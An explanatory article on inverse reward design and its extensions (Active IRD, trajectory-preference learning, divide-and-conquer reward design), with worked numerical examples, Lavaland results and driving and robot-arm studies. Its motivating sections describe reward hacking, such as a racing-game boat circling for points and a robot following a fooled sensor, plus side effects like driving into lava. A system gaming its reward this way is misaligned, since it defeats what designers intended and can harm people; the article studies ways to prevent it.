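# Attempts to extend inverse reward design from gridworlds to driving and robotics

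## Inverse reward design and its first gridworld test (2017)

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring what an engineer wants a robot to do from the reward function the engineer wrote for it. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, and planning software searches for the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers often get the formula slightly wrong, typically because they wrote it with some situations in mind and the robot later meets others. IRD treats the written formula as evidence of what the engineer wants and computes a probability distribution over the formulas the engineer may have meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) and tested it in a small simulated grid.

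"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. Her reward function doesn't account for lava, because there is none where she works. If the robot later encounters lava, the function gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it. Researchers call this a negative side effect. A related failure, reward hacking, occurs when a robot earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles in place to collect points and never finishes the race.

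Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author, described a more practical case in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A company that makes household robots might fill a warehouse with mock living rooms, have its roboticists adjust the reward function until the robot tidies all of them properly, and then sell the robot. IRD is an attempt to specify what the robot should be unsure about once it leaves the warehouse.

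### Rewards, features and proxies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as the squares of a grid), a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps available. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns actions to states, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The path a robot takes is its trajectory.

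Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are linear in features. A feature is a measured quantity, such as the number of grass squares on a path or the distance to a person. Each feature has a weight, so choosing a reward function means choosing a few numbers. The reward for a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), the sum of its feature totals φ(ξ), each multiplied by its weight in w.

IRD distinguishes two sets of reward weights. The true reward is the one that would express what the designer wants in every environment, and the robot never has access to it. The proxy reward is the one the designer writes down with a training environment in mind, though the robot later operates in a test environment that may differ. In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues formalised the forward problem of finding the proxy that produces the best behaviour, given a true reward, an environment and a planner.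 IRD inverts this problem. It uses the proxy, the training environment, the set of available proxies and a model of how the robot plans to infer which true rewards would have led a designer to choose that proxy.

### The designer model

The method rests on the assumption that designers tend to choose proxy rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. This assumption does not cover behaviour elsewhere. If two candidate true rewards assign the same values to everything that could happen in training, the proxy is equally good evidence for both, even if one heavily penalises lava and the proxy does not include lava.

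To turn the assumption into a probability, let p be a proxy and Φ(p) the average feature totals of the behaviour that p produces in training. The designer model is

P(p | w) ∝ exp(β × w·Φ(p)).

The product w·Φ(p) is the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy induces. The number β, often called rationality, sets how reliably the designer picks good proxies. At β = 0, every proxy is equally likely and the designer's choice carries no information. When β is large, the designer almost always picks the best proxy available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects the robot to plan near-optimally, so that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its proxy reward.

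Bayes' rule inverts the model. Multiply the probability of the observed proxy under each candidate w by the prior probability of that candidate, rescale, and the result is the posterior, the distribution over true rewards once the proxy has been taken into account:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·Φ(p)) / Z(w).

The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·Φ(q)) over every proxy q that the designer could have chosen. Dividing by it makes the designer model's probabilities sum to one.

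Inverse reward design is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, but it infers the reward from a reward function someone wrote instead of from demonstrations of good behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare it to the way people interpret speech. In both cases, the meaning of a choice depends on the alternatives that were not chosen. For example, a listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

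### A worked example

In a small numerical example, training route A crosses four dirt squares and training route B crosses two grass squares. The designer has two proxy rewards to choose from, one leading to each route, and picks the one that leads to A. There are three equally probable candidates for the true weights on dirt, grass and lava, and β = 1. At test, the robot can take a shortcut over one dirt square and one lava square, or a detour over five dirt squares.

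| True weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Route A | Route B | Probability of choosing A's proxy | Posterior | Shortcut at test | Detour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −1 | −5 |
| (−1, −3, −6) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −7 | −5 |
| (−3, −1, 0) | −12 | −2 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | −3 | −15 |

The 0.88 is exp(−4) divided by the sum of exp(−4) and exp(−6). A designer who disliked dirt more than grass would hardly ever have picked the proxy for A, so the third candidate has almost no posterior probability. The first two are equally probable because they differ only in the weight on lava, and no training route touches lava. The posterior therefore leaves little doubt about dirt and grass but does not settle the weight on lava, which is the kind of uncertainty the method is meant to produce.

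### Computing the normalising constant

The constant Z(w) stops the inference from favouring rewards that score everything highly, but it also causes most of the computational trouble. Take a fourth candidate with weights (−0.1, −0.1, 0), which barely penalises either terrain. Route A scores −0.4 under it, and exp(−0.4) is about 37 times exp(−4), so without the constant this candidate would beat the first two. With the constant, the probability of choosing A's proxy under this candidate is only 0.45, because route B scores slightly higher.

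Z(w) also sums over proxies and changes with w, unlike the usual constant in Bayes' rule, which sums over candidate true rewards, has the same value for all of them, and cancels when two candidates are compared. In the reviews that NIPS published on *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one referee mistook Z(w) for the usual constant, suspected confusion at the core of the paper, and revised the score after the authors explained the difference.

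The sum is easy to compute with two proxies, but the designer could usually have written any of infinitely many weight vectors, so nobody can add up all the terms. Each term also takes a lot of computation, because finding Φ(q), the behaviour that q produces, means solving a planning problem. Statisticians call a likelihood with this kind of normalizing constant "doubly intractable". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations.

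One is to sample. Draw N weight vectors w₀, w₁ and so on, solve the planning problem for each, and use

Ẑ(w) = exp(β × w·Φ(w)) + Σ exp(β × w·Φ(wᵢ)).

The first term is the behaviour that would result if the designer wrote down the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by trial that including it helped. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell suggests that it helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials approximates the whole sum fairly well, and the behaviour that is optimal for w supplies that term. In the worked example, if the sample contained only proxies leading to route B, the estimated "probability" of A's proxy under the first candidate would be exp(−4)/exp(−6), or about 7.4, whereas with the first term included it cannot exceed one.

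(Readers who go back to the original should know that the formula has suffered in print. The conference text by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues omits β from the first term, and another copy omits the exponential too. A corrected copy of *Inverse Reward Design* and the thesis both have it as above.)

The thesis also describes how much computation this takes. The planning problems for the sampled wᵢ need to be solved only once, but each new candidate w considered during inference requires solving one more. This takes little computation on a small grid; a later section gives the calculations for larger problems.

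The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a way of learning rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the software works out how the robot would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. A more reliable designer counts as more demonstrations. In the worked example, the two constants agree at β = 1 because each proxy corresponds to exactly one route. They differ at β = 2, where the designer model gives A's proxy a probability of 0.98 under the first candidate, while two imagined demonstrations of route A have a joint probability of 0.78. The second method is therefore an approximation, but it keeps the central idea that a proxy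 is evidence only of what good behaviour looks like in training.

### Planning with the mean and planning for the worst case

The standard way to plan with a posterior is to maximise expected reward. Because rewards are linear in the weights, this is the same as planning with the average weights, which reduces the robot's uncertainty about lava to a single intermediate value. In the worked example, the average weights are (−1, −3, −3), ignoring the negligible third candidate. The shortcut then scores −4 and the detour −5, so the robot crosses the lava.

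Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, which favours behaviour that does well even under unfavourable rewards in the posterior. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case score across the set. Under the first two candidates, the shortcut's worst score is −7 and the detour's is −5, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot's choice depends on taking the worst case over samples rather than over every conceivable reward. The third candidate has a posterior probability of about one in 39,000, so a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly miss it. If the sample included it, the detour's worst score would drop to −15 and the robot would choose the lava. The thesis notes that the procedure approximates value-at-risk, a standard financial risk measure that looks at a low percentile of the outcomes. The number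 of samples determines how low that percentile is, and so how cautious the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that finding the reason took a long time. The training environment provides information about differences in reward between trajectories, but not about absolute levels. Shifting every trajectory's features in training by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged, which the paper proves for both the exact posterior and the maximum-entropy approximation. Two sampled reward functions may therefore rank routes the same way but give them quite different absolute values. Averaging over enough samples evens out these differences, but worst-case planning takes a minimum, so it can end up selecting whichever reward function has the lowest values overall.

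In the worked example, an arbitrary choice of zero determines whether the robot crosses the lava. Suppose a programmer measures all features relative to the shortcut, so that the shortcut scores zero under every candidate. The detour then scores −4 under the first candidate and +2 under the second. Its worst score, −4, is below zero, so the robot crosses the lava. If the programmer measures features relative to the detour instead, the shortcut scores +4 and −2. Its worst score, −2, is below the detour's zero, so the robot takes the detour. Under each candidate, the better route is the same in both cases.

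The remedy is to choose a reference point, a behaviour that must have the same value under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. With the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. With the average feature totals from training, it tends to reproduce the mixture of terrain it would have crossed in training. The third option subtracts from each reward the logarithm of its maximum-entropy constant, which is roughly the total reward available in the environment. In the worked example, the training reference is route A, which is worth −4 under both surviving candidates. Relative to route A, the shortcut scores +3 under one candidate and −3 under the other, while the detour scores −1 under both, so the detour wins on its worst-case score.

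So the reference point is also the designer's instruction for what the robot should do when in doubt. Hadfield-Menell made this point in the interview, saying that if a robot is to act differently when the posterior is uninformative, someone has to specify what it does then, and inference cannot determine it.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, questioned whether worst-case planning is justified at all. Under the posterior, the unfamiliar terrain could as easily be a magic carpet that carries the robot to its goal as a pool of lava, and an expected-reward maximiser is right to treat the two possibilities evenly. Hadfield-Menell replied that designers know surprises can be catastrophic, and that the prior leaves this out. One could add this knowledge to the prior by giving extreme bad outcomes more weight. Filan pointed out that the heavy tail would have to be on the bad side only, since a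 symmetrical one leaves the average unchanged. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and regarded risk aversion as a way to get the same caution without having to specify the tail. This seems a reasonable engineering argument, but it means that the robot avoids lava as much because of an added preference for caution as because of the inference.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in a gridworld they named Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over target, dirt, grass and lava squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, generated so that neighbouring squares tended to match. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally when planning with robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, under each of the two approximations to the normalising constant. They measured the share of runs in which the robot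 entered a lava square.

There were four conditions. Two were proofs of concept, in which the robot had ready-made features for terrain types:

- **Side effects.** The robot has an indicator for lava, but since lava never occurs in training, every possible weight on that indicator fits the proxy equally well. A literal planner uses whatever weight the proxy contains.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each report the terrain, and in training they always agree. At test, lava reads as target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A proxy that relies on the fooled sensor sends a literal planner towards the lava. Under IRD, a reward that relies on the other sensor is just as probable, and worst-case planning heads for the target on which both agree.

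The other two conditions dropped the indicators. Each terrain type instead produced a vector of 50 numbers drawn at random from its own distribution, and the robot saw only these numbers. The designer intended values of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot lava.

- **Raw observations.** The researchers took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicts the intended value directly from the 50 numbers.
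- **Classifier features.** They built a classifier that labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and put the intended values on its labels. Lava has no label of its own, so it must come out as one of the other three.

IRD reduced lava entries in both proof-of-concept conditions, and did about as well with raw observations. The raw-observation result is the most interesting of the four because the robot had no lava detector and had not been told that lava exists. Many linear reward formulas fit the familiar terrain equally well but assign different rewards to the unfamiliar observations that lava produces, and worst-case planning avoids terrain where the rewards differ.

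With classifier features, every method did much worse. The literal planner suffered because a test map holds several lava squares, and the classifier probably mislabels at least one of them as the target. IRD suffered because it had to find a linear reward that matches behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, while also discovering where that reward is unreliable. This weakness is worrying because Alice's robot in the motivating story also relied on a trained perception system feeding a hand-written reward.

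The size of the improvements is hard to state because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the shares as bars in a chart and give no numbers in the text. The vertical axis runs to 0.4 for the proofs of concept and to 0.8 for the harder pair.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planner through a preliminary comparison that used the same side-effect and reward-hacking features as the main experiment. This limits what one can conclude from those two results, since the planner had already been chosen to suit them. The comparison covered six variants, combining the three reference points with two ways of taking the minimum. One way picks a single worst reward for the whole trajectory, and the other picks the worst reward separately at each step, which is more pessimistic. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust, probably because a small sample need only contain one bad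 reward for each type of terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs one reward that is bad for all of them. Among the reference points, average training features did best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed to the similarity of the training and test maps. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

The measure favours caution, since a robot that never moved would never enter lava and so would score perfectly. Later studies usually report regret, the true reward lost by planning with the written or inferred reward instead of the true one. Long detours and missed targets would have increased the robot's regret. No test map contained a new terrain that was harmless or useful, so the tests did not measure what a robot loses by avoiding new terrain.

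The experiments also had no actual designer. The researchers drew the proxy reward uniformly at random in the proof-of-concept conditions and fixed its values themselves in the other two. The Lavaland runs therefore test what follows if the designer model is right. They could not test whether engineers actually choose rewards that way.

### The limits named in 2017

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They identified planning as the bottleneck because the inference repeatedly solves planning problems, which is feasible on a grid but quickly becomes infeasible in complicated environments. They hoped to use planners that only approximate the best behaviour, or learned models that would predict it. One referee had described the test environments as "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes), adequate as a proof of concept, and had asked for a discussion of the approximations'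 complexity and a trial on a real-world problem with a reward supplied by a person.

The method was also restricted to linear rewards. The posterior can only contain rewards that the features can express, so inference cannot recover the true reward if no candidate is close to it. The paper gives the example of a version of Lavaland that encodes terrain as red, green and blue colour values. No weighted sum of these three values is likely to rank the terrains as the designer does. In the worked example, the equivalent would be a robot with no lava feature and no other measurement that lava affects, so its posterior would show no uncertainty about lava.

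The model of designer error was also simple, treating mistakes as independent random slips that are more frequent when they do little harm. Real engineers may repeat the same mistake, for instance by always forgetting the same kind of hazard. The researchers planned richer error models and studies with human subjects to check them, but had not run any such studies. Hadfield-Menell later added that the model leaves out useful information, because designers tend to choose training environments that show what they care about rather than picking them at random.

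Worst-case planning avoids good surprises along with bad ones. A robot that steers around lava because it is unfamiliar will also steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions when the posterior leaves something important uncertain would solve this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that suggestion, and other projects let designers write separate rewards for separate environments or showed them traffic scenes in which their reward might fail.

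## Asking designers to choose among candidate rewards (2018–2019)

Engineers usually revise a reward function several times, watching what the robot does and adjusting the weights. Inverse reward design uses only the final version. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed organising this trial and error as a series of queries. In each query, the designer picks which of a set of candidate rewards works best in the training environment. The software uses the answer to update the posterior and select the next query. Gleave and Shah, both researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), presented the method at a workshop on goal specification in July 2018 (CHAI, 2018).

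### A forgotten dislike of overnight flights

The running example is a shopping assistant that books flights for Alice, who also designs its reward. Alice dislikes overnight flights but forgets to include this in the reward. If the best flight in training happens to leave in the daytime, the assistant still books it, and Alice stops adjusting the reward. Her final proxy reward is good evidence of which flight is best in training, but poor evidence of how she would rank the others.

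Suppose there are three flights in training, and each $100 of the price lowers the reward by 1. Alice may not mind overnight flights, or she may dislike them as much as paying an extra $440. Both possibilities are equally likely, and β = 1.

| Flight | True reward if Alice doesn't mind overnight flights | True reward if she dislikes them |
|---|---|---|
| $200, daytime | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| $300, overnight | −3.0 | −7.4 |
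| $520, daytime | −5.2 | −5.2 |

If Alice can choose among rewards that lead to each of the three flights, she will probably pick the one that leads to the $200 flight whether or not she minds overnight flights. Under the designer model, the probability of this choice is 0.71 if she doesn't mind them and 0.96 if she does. Her choice therefore raises the probability that she dislikes overnight flights only from 0.50 to 0.57.

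If the best option is removed, Alice has to choose between a reward that leads to the $300 overnight flight and one that leads to the $520 daytime flight. She picks the first with probability 0.90 if she doesn't mind flying overnight, and the second with probability 0.90 if she does. Both rewards are bad, but the assistant can learn from her choice what to do when the $200 flight has sold out.

### What a question is worth

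The software needs a way to find such questions without knowing the answers. Mindermann and colleagues use information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the true reward. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero when one possibility is certain. For a query Q with possible answers a,

IG(Q) = H(w) − Σ P(a | Q) × H(w | a, Q).

The first term is the entropy of the current distribution over true rewards. The second is the entropy that would remain after each answer, weighted by the answer's probability. That probability comes from the designer model, averaged over the candidate true rewards.

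Before the two-flight question, the uncertainty is one bit. Either answer leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question provides about 0.53 bits of information, compared with only 0.13 for the three-flight question.

The gap widens as the designer becomes more reliable. At β = 5, the two-flight question yields almost exactly one bit and the three-flight question about 0.003 bits. A reliable designer nearly always picks the best reward on offer, so the choice provides almost no information when the same reward is best under both hypotheses. An unreliable designer's occasional mistakes provide some information because their pattern depends on the true reward. This weakness of ordinary IRD is the main argument for asking about rewards that nobody would want to use.

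### Two kinds of query

After each answer, the software applies the IRD update, treating the rewards in the query as the designer's only options. The normalising constant sums over just those rewards, so a query with five rewards needs five terms.

A *discrete query* is a short list of complete reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues drew a pool of 100 proxies and computed the trajectories that each produces in training before any questioning began. The software then only had to multiply candidate weights by stored feature totals, with no planning between questions. It built each list greedily, adding at each step the proxy that most increased the information gain. This took fewer than 500 evaluations for a list of five, while checking all of the roughly 75 million possible lists would have taken too long.

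In a *feature query*, the designer sets a few weights while the software holds the others fixed. To score these queries, Mindermann and colleagues allowed nine values for one free weight, five for each of two, or three for each of three, so a query covers 9, 25 or 27 reward functions. A designer could use a finer scale when answering.

The fixed weights affect how much the software can learn. If the weight on price is so large that the assistant always books the cheapest flight, Alice can change the overnight weight without seeing any difference. The researchers therefore used random search and gradient descent to look for informative fixed weights. This takes more computation than a discrete query, because the software has to plan new behaviour for each new setting. They found that choosing only which weights to free avoided much of this computation and still gave good results.

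### Tests with simulated designers

There were two test domains. In the flight domain, the assistant picks one of 100 flights and the episode ends. Each flight has 20 features drawn at random from a normal distribution, so no feature stands for price or departure time. The other domain, "Chilly World", is a 10×10 grid with 20 objects and randomly placed walls. Some objects are "hot" and attract the robot, others are "cold", and the features are the distances to each object. Test grids contain the same objects in new places, so a robot that has learned only where to go in the training grids will do badly.

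The software kept about a million candidate true rewards and asked 20 queries. Mindermann and colleagues then measured regret in 100 test environments. They planned with the average reward under the posterior instead of planning for the worst case, as the 2017 experiments did. Active IRD thus uses queries to reduce uncertainty but does not add caution about the uncertainty that remains.

The baseline was "full IRD", in which the designer chooses from the whole pool every time. Full IRD did better at first, but small queries overtook it after about five questions and reached much lower regret. This fits the flight example, where a choice from the whole menu soon stops being informative. The early advantage of large queries also makes sense. Identifying one of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, and a choice between two rewards supplies at most one bit, while a choice among ten can supply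 up to 3.3.

Larger discrete queries also led to lower total regret over the session. This result assumes that designers answer long lists as accurately as short ones, which Mindermann and colleagues called unrealistic. Feature queries worked well even with a single free weight, so they are more practical if designers find long lists tiring.

A further experiment made the true reward quadratic, so that it could depend on squares and products of features, while the designer still saw only linear proxies. This is possible because a query uses proxies only to generate behaviour, which the designer judges by the true reward. The software can then fit any form of reward function to those judgements. Feature queries again did better than both random queries and repeated full IRD. When the inference used a linear model of the true reward, however, it reached low entropy but still had high regret,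 so low entropy does not guarantee that the inference has found the right reward.

These conditions favoured the method. The simulated designer followed the software's designer model exactly, with the same value of β, 0.5. At that setting, a designer picks the better of two rewards 90% of the time when the behaviours they produce differ by 4.4 in true reward. With weights between −9 and 9 on 20 features, two random flights usually differ by far more, so the designer should rarely have erred. The true reward was also always one of the million candidates. No human designer answered a query, and neither domain had the continuous movement of a car or a robot arm. Mindermann and colleagues described the work as a conceptual investigation and listed user studies and more realistic environments as future work.

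### Comparing rewards or comparing trajectories

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had already asked people simpler questions in a more realistic setting, a driving simulator with other moving vehicles. Their software generated pairs of trajectories, people chose the one they preferred from each pair, and the software inferred a reward from their choices. It learned faster than versions that chose questions passively or did not generate their own, and the researchers followed the simulations with a user study.

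Mindermann and colleagues considered this the closest work to their own and argued that comparing rewards has advantages. The space of rewards is usually much smaller and more structured than the space of trajectories, so good questions should be easier to find. A feature query can cover many rewards at once, and a designer who understands the features can set weights without watching any behaviour. A designer who does watch sees trajectories that are optimal for some reward, which should be easier to interpret than random ones.

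The mathematics of the two approaches is nearly identical. In the trajectory method, the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A | w) = exp(w·φ(A)) / [exp(w·φ(A)) + exp(w·φ(B))].

If each proxy leads to a single trajectory, this is the IRD designer model with two proxies and β = 1. So when the designer answers a two-reward query by watching the results, it is a trajectory query that restricts which trajectories may appear. Active IRD and trajectory comparisons can both include queries about poor behaviour, so the overnight-flight argument is a reason to prefer Active IRD to ordinary IRD, but not to trajectory comparisons.

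Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had already applied the same restriction in a driving simulator in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. They built 7,000 questions from 19 plausible rewards and 40 road situations. Every trajectory was optimal for some reward, so users were "essentially comparing reward functions". A follow-up question asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, best explained the user's preference. Ten people answered 20 questions with the follow-up and 20 without it. In new traffic scenes, they chose the behaviour learned from the questions with the follow-up 74% of the time.

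Basu and colleagues' pilot study also estimated β from real people, which Active IRD did not. The estimate was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when participants also answered the feature question. Basu and colleagues suggested that the second set of questions may have been easier, since the software had picked trajectories that differed in only a few features. If so, β depends on the question as well as the person, and using a single fixed value, as the Active IRD tests did, is a simplification.

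The claim about search has some support. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) timed the 2017 method at 79.2 seconds per driving question. They cut this to about 5.5 seconds by generating questions ten at a time from 500,000 trajectory pairs computed in advance. Active IRD similarly limits its search to a pool of 100 proxies. Batching requires more questions, because the software cannot use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question.

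Ten people then answered 150 of these batched questions in each of two simulations. In the driving task, 70 questions were enough to produce safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. The reward had four hand-written features: lane position, speed, heading and distance to other cars. So methods that search for questions among trajectories still use engineered features when they learn.

It is less clear whether people find optimal trajectories easier to compare, because the way the software scores questions also matters. Sadigh and colleagues had used volume removal, which looks for the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the candidate weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question comparing two identical trajectories maximises this measure. Either answer has probability one half under every candidate, so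 it appears to remove half the total probability, but the candidates' relative probabilities don't change and the answer provides no information. The method had worked in practice because the optimiser usually stopped at some other question.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the measure Mindermann and colleagues had used for rewards. One can rewrite it as

IG(Q) = H(a | Q) − Σ P(w) × H(a | w, Q),

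which is the software's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. A high score therefore requires a question that the software cannot predict but the person can answer confidently. Fifteen people tried both measures in driving and ball-tossing simulations, and twelve tried them on a physical Fetch robot. They rated the information-gain questions easier in every setting, although the candidate trajectories in the simulations came from random actions. Good scoring can thus make questions easier without any restriction to optimal behaviour.

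Restricting the trajectories remained useful. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Erdem Bıyık built sets of 200 driving trajectories by drawing random reward weights and computing the best trajectory for each.

Nobody in this line of work had the same people answer both reward queries and trajectory queries about the same task. Mindermann and colleagues said they would like to test the hypothesis that reward queries are more efficient. Feature queries have the strongest case for adding something new, because setting a weight is a different task from choosing between two videos. Comparing pairs of complete rewards seems to offer only a small advantage over comparing trajectories, and the evidence from drivers and robots came from the trajectory research.

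Choosing questions by information gain about weights can also produce questions whose answers don't affect which policy is best, a weakness that both approaches share. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a robot that collects food in a gridworld and doesn't know which foods its user likes. Both routes that could be best pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the user's opinion of either fruit doesn't affect the choice. With standard methods, the robot would ask about all four foods, but asking about the other two is enough. Lindner and colleagues therefore select questions that distinguish among the policies that could plausibly be best.

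Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the same criticism and let the engineer specify which differences between rewards matter. In simulated tests, their software learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient by asking about one model of arm, then applied the reward to another. It did better than choosing questions by information gain about the weights. They also observe that an earlier method, which shows the user the best trajectories for two rewards that conflict sharply, implicitly makes the user choose between those rewards. That earlier method is close to a two-item query in Active IRD, except that it selects queries by regret instead of entropy.

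### The weight of a feature that never appears

Active IRD does not solve the problem that motivated IRD. If lava is absent from training, its reward weight has no effect on the designer's answers, so those answers provide no information about it. The same is true of harmless or valuable new terrain, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had hoped a robot could learn to recognise by asking questions.

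A designer could in principle set a lava weight directly in a feature query. But someone would already need to have built a lava feature, and the software would have to treat the answer as a plain statement of preference, because the designer would have no difference in training behaviour to judge.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledged the limitation and proposed addressing it by choosing training environments as well as rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) applied the queries to successive batches of environments, and researchers working on driving developed a separate method for finding informative environments.

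## A separate reward for each environment, tested on a simulated robot arm (2018)

In active IRD, a designer answers questions about many rewards in the same training environment. Engineers more often need one reward that works in many environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and their software then infers which true rewards would explain all of these proxies. They call this independent design, in contrast to joint design, the usual practice of writing a single reward for all the environments.

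Neither the original IRD experiments nor the Active IRD tests had involved a human designer. Ratner and colleagues ran five user studies with 30 to 80 participants each, four on grids and one on a simulated robot arm.

### Why tuning one reward goes in circles

A robot arm in a home has to balance staying clear of furniture, giving fragile objects a wider berth, and keeping a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. An engineer who adjusts the weights on these aims until the arm behaves well in one room often finds that it now misbehaves in another. Developers of self-driving cars have the same trouble. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which builds on the Apollo driving software, describes substantial human effort to tune rewards in simulation and on the road. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) still describes considerable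 manual effort.

A small example shows how the tuning can loop. An arm carries a cup across two rooms. Its designer's preferences amount to penalties of 1 for each extra unit of path length, 3 for passing close to a person and 1 for passing close to a vase, but the designer has never put them into numbers. The direct route passes close to a person in the first room and close to a vase in the second. A detour adds two units of length in either room, so the arm should take the detour in the room with the person and the direct route in the room with the vase.

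| Penalties (length, person, vase) | Person room: direct, detour | Vase room: direct, detour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −1, −2 | −1, −2 | Too close to the person |
| (0.4, 1, 1) | −1, −0.8 | −1, −0.8 | Needless detour around the vase |
| (1, 3, 1) | −3, −2 | −1, −2 | Right in both rooms |

The designer starts with every penalty at 1, and the arm goes too close to the person. Lowering the length penalty corrects that, but in the room with the vase the arm now makes a pointless detour. Restoring the length penalty removes the detour, but the arm again goes too close to the person. Only raising the person penalty fixes both rooms, and each further room adds conditions that the same three penalties have to meet.

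Under independent design, the designer can stop much earlier, with penalties of (0.4, 1, 1) for the person room and (1, 1, 1) for the vase room. Each produces the right path in its own room, though neither is the true reward. Combining them is difficult. If the penalties are averaged to (0.7, 1, 1), the direct route in the person room scores −1 and the detour −1.4, so the arm again goes too close to the person.

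### Combining the separate rewards

Ratner and colleagues apply the designer model from IRD to each proxy in its own environment. They also assume conditional independence, which means that the designer works on each environment afresh, guided only by the true reward and not by the proxies already written. The posterior is then a product with one factor for each environment:

P(w | p₁, …, p_N) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(p_N | w, M_N).

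Here w is a candidate for the true reward weights, Mᵢ is one of the N training environments, and pᵢ is the proxy the designer wrote for Mᵢ. A proxy affects the posterior only through the best path it produces in its own environment.

In the two-room example, suppose the software knows that extra length costs 1 per unit and that the person and vase penalties are each either 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that β is 2.2 and that half of the rewards the designer could write lead to each route. In the person room, the designer writes a reward that leads to the detour. The detour is better by 1 if the true person penalty is 3 and worse by 1 if it is 1, so the designer model gives this choice a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. The person penalty is therefore 3 with probability 0.9. The room contains no vase, so it provides no information about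 the vase penalty. By the same reasoning, the direct route in the vase room makes the vase penalty 1 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

| | Vase penalty 1 | Vase penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Person penalty 3** | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| **Person penalty 1** | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Now the arm enters a third room, where it has to squeeze past either the person or the vase. Passing the vase is better with probability 0.81 and worse with probability 0.01, and otherwise the two are equally bad. Neither training room contained both a person and a vase, but the software can still infer this trade-off because both rooms compared their object with path length. Without some feature that links the environments, separate rewards would leave the relative weights of the person and the vase uncertain.

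Real reward weights vary continuously, so the software cannot list all the candidates and proxies in a table. As in IRD, it estimates the normalising constant by Monte Carlo sampling, but each environment now has its own constant, Zᵢ(w). Ratner and colleagues draw K random reward vectors, with each weight between 0 and 1, and find the best path for each vector in each environment. With five environments, there are 5K planning problems. The software can solve them in advance because they leave out the term for the candidate's own best behaviour, which had helped in the 2017 experiments. The estimate may therefore be poor for a candidate if none of the sampled vectors produces its best path.

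The software then samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm. It starts from some candidate w and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one, so it accepts a change that halves the probability half the time. Over many steps, the candidates it visits form a sample from the posterior. The algorithm uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the Zᵢ(w) are the only constants that the software has to estimate.

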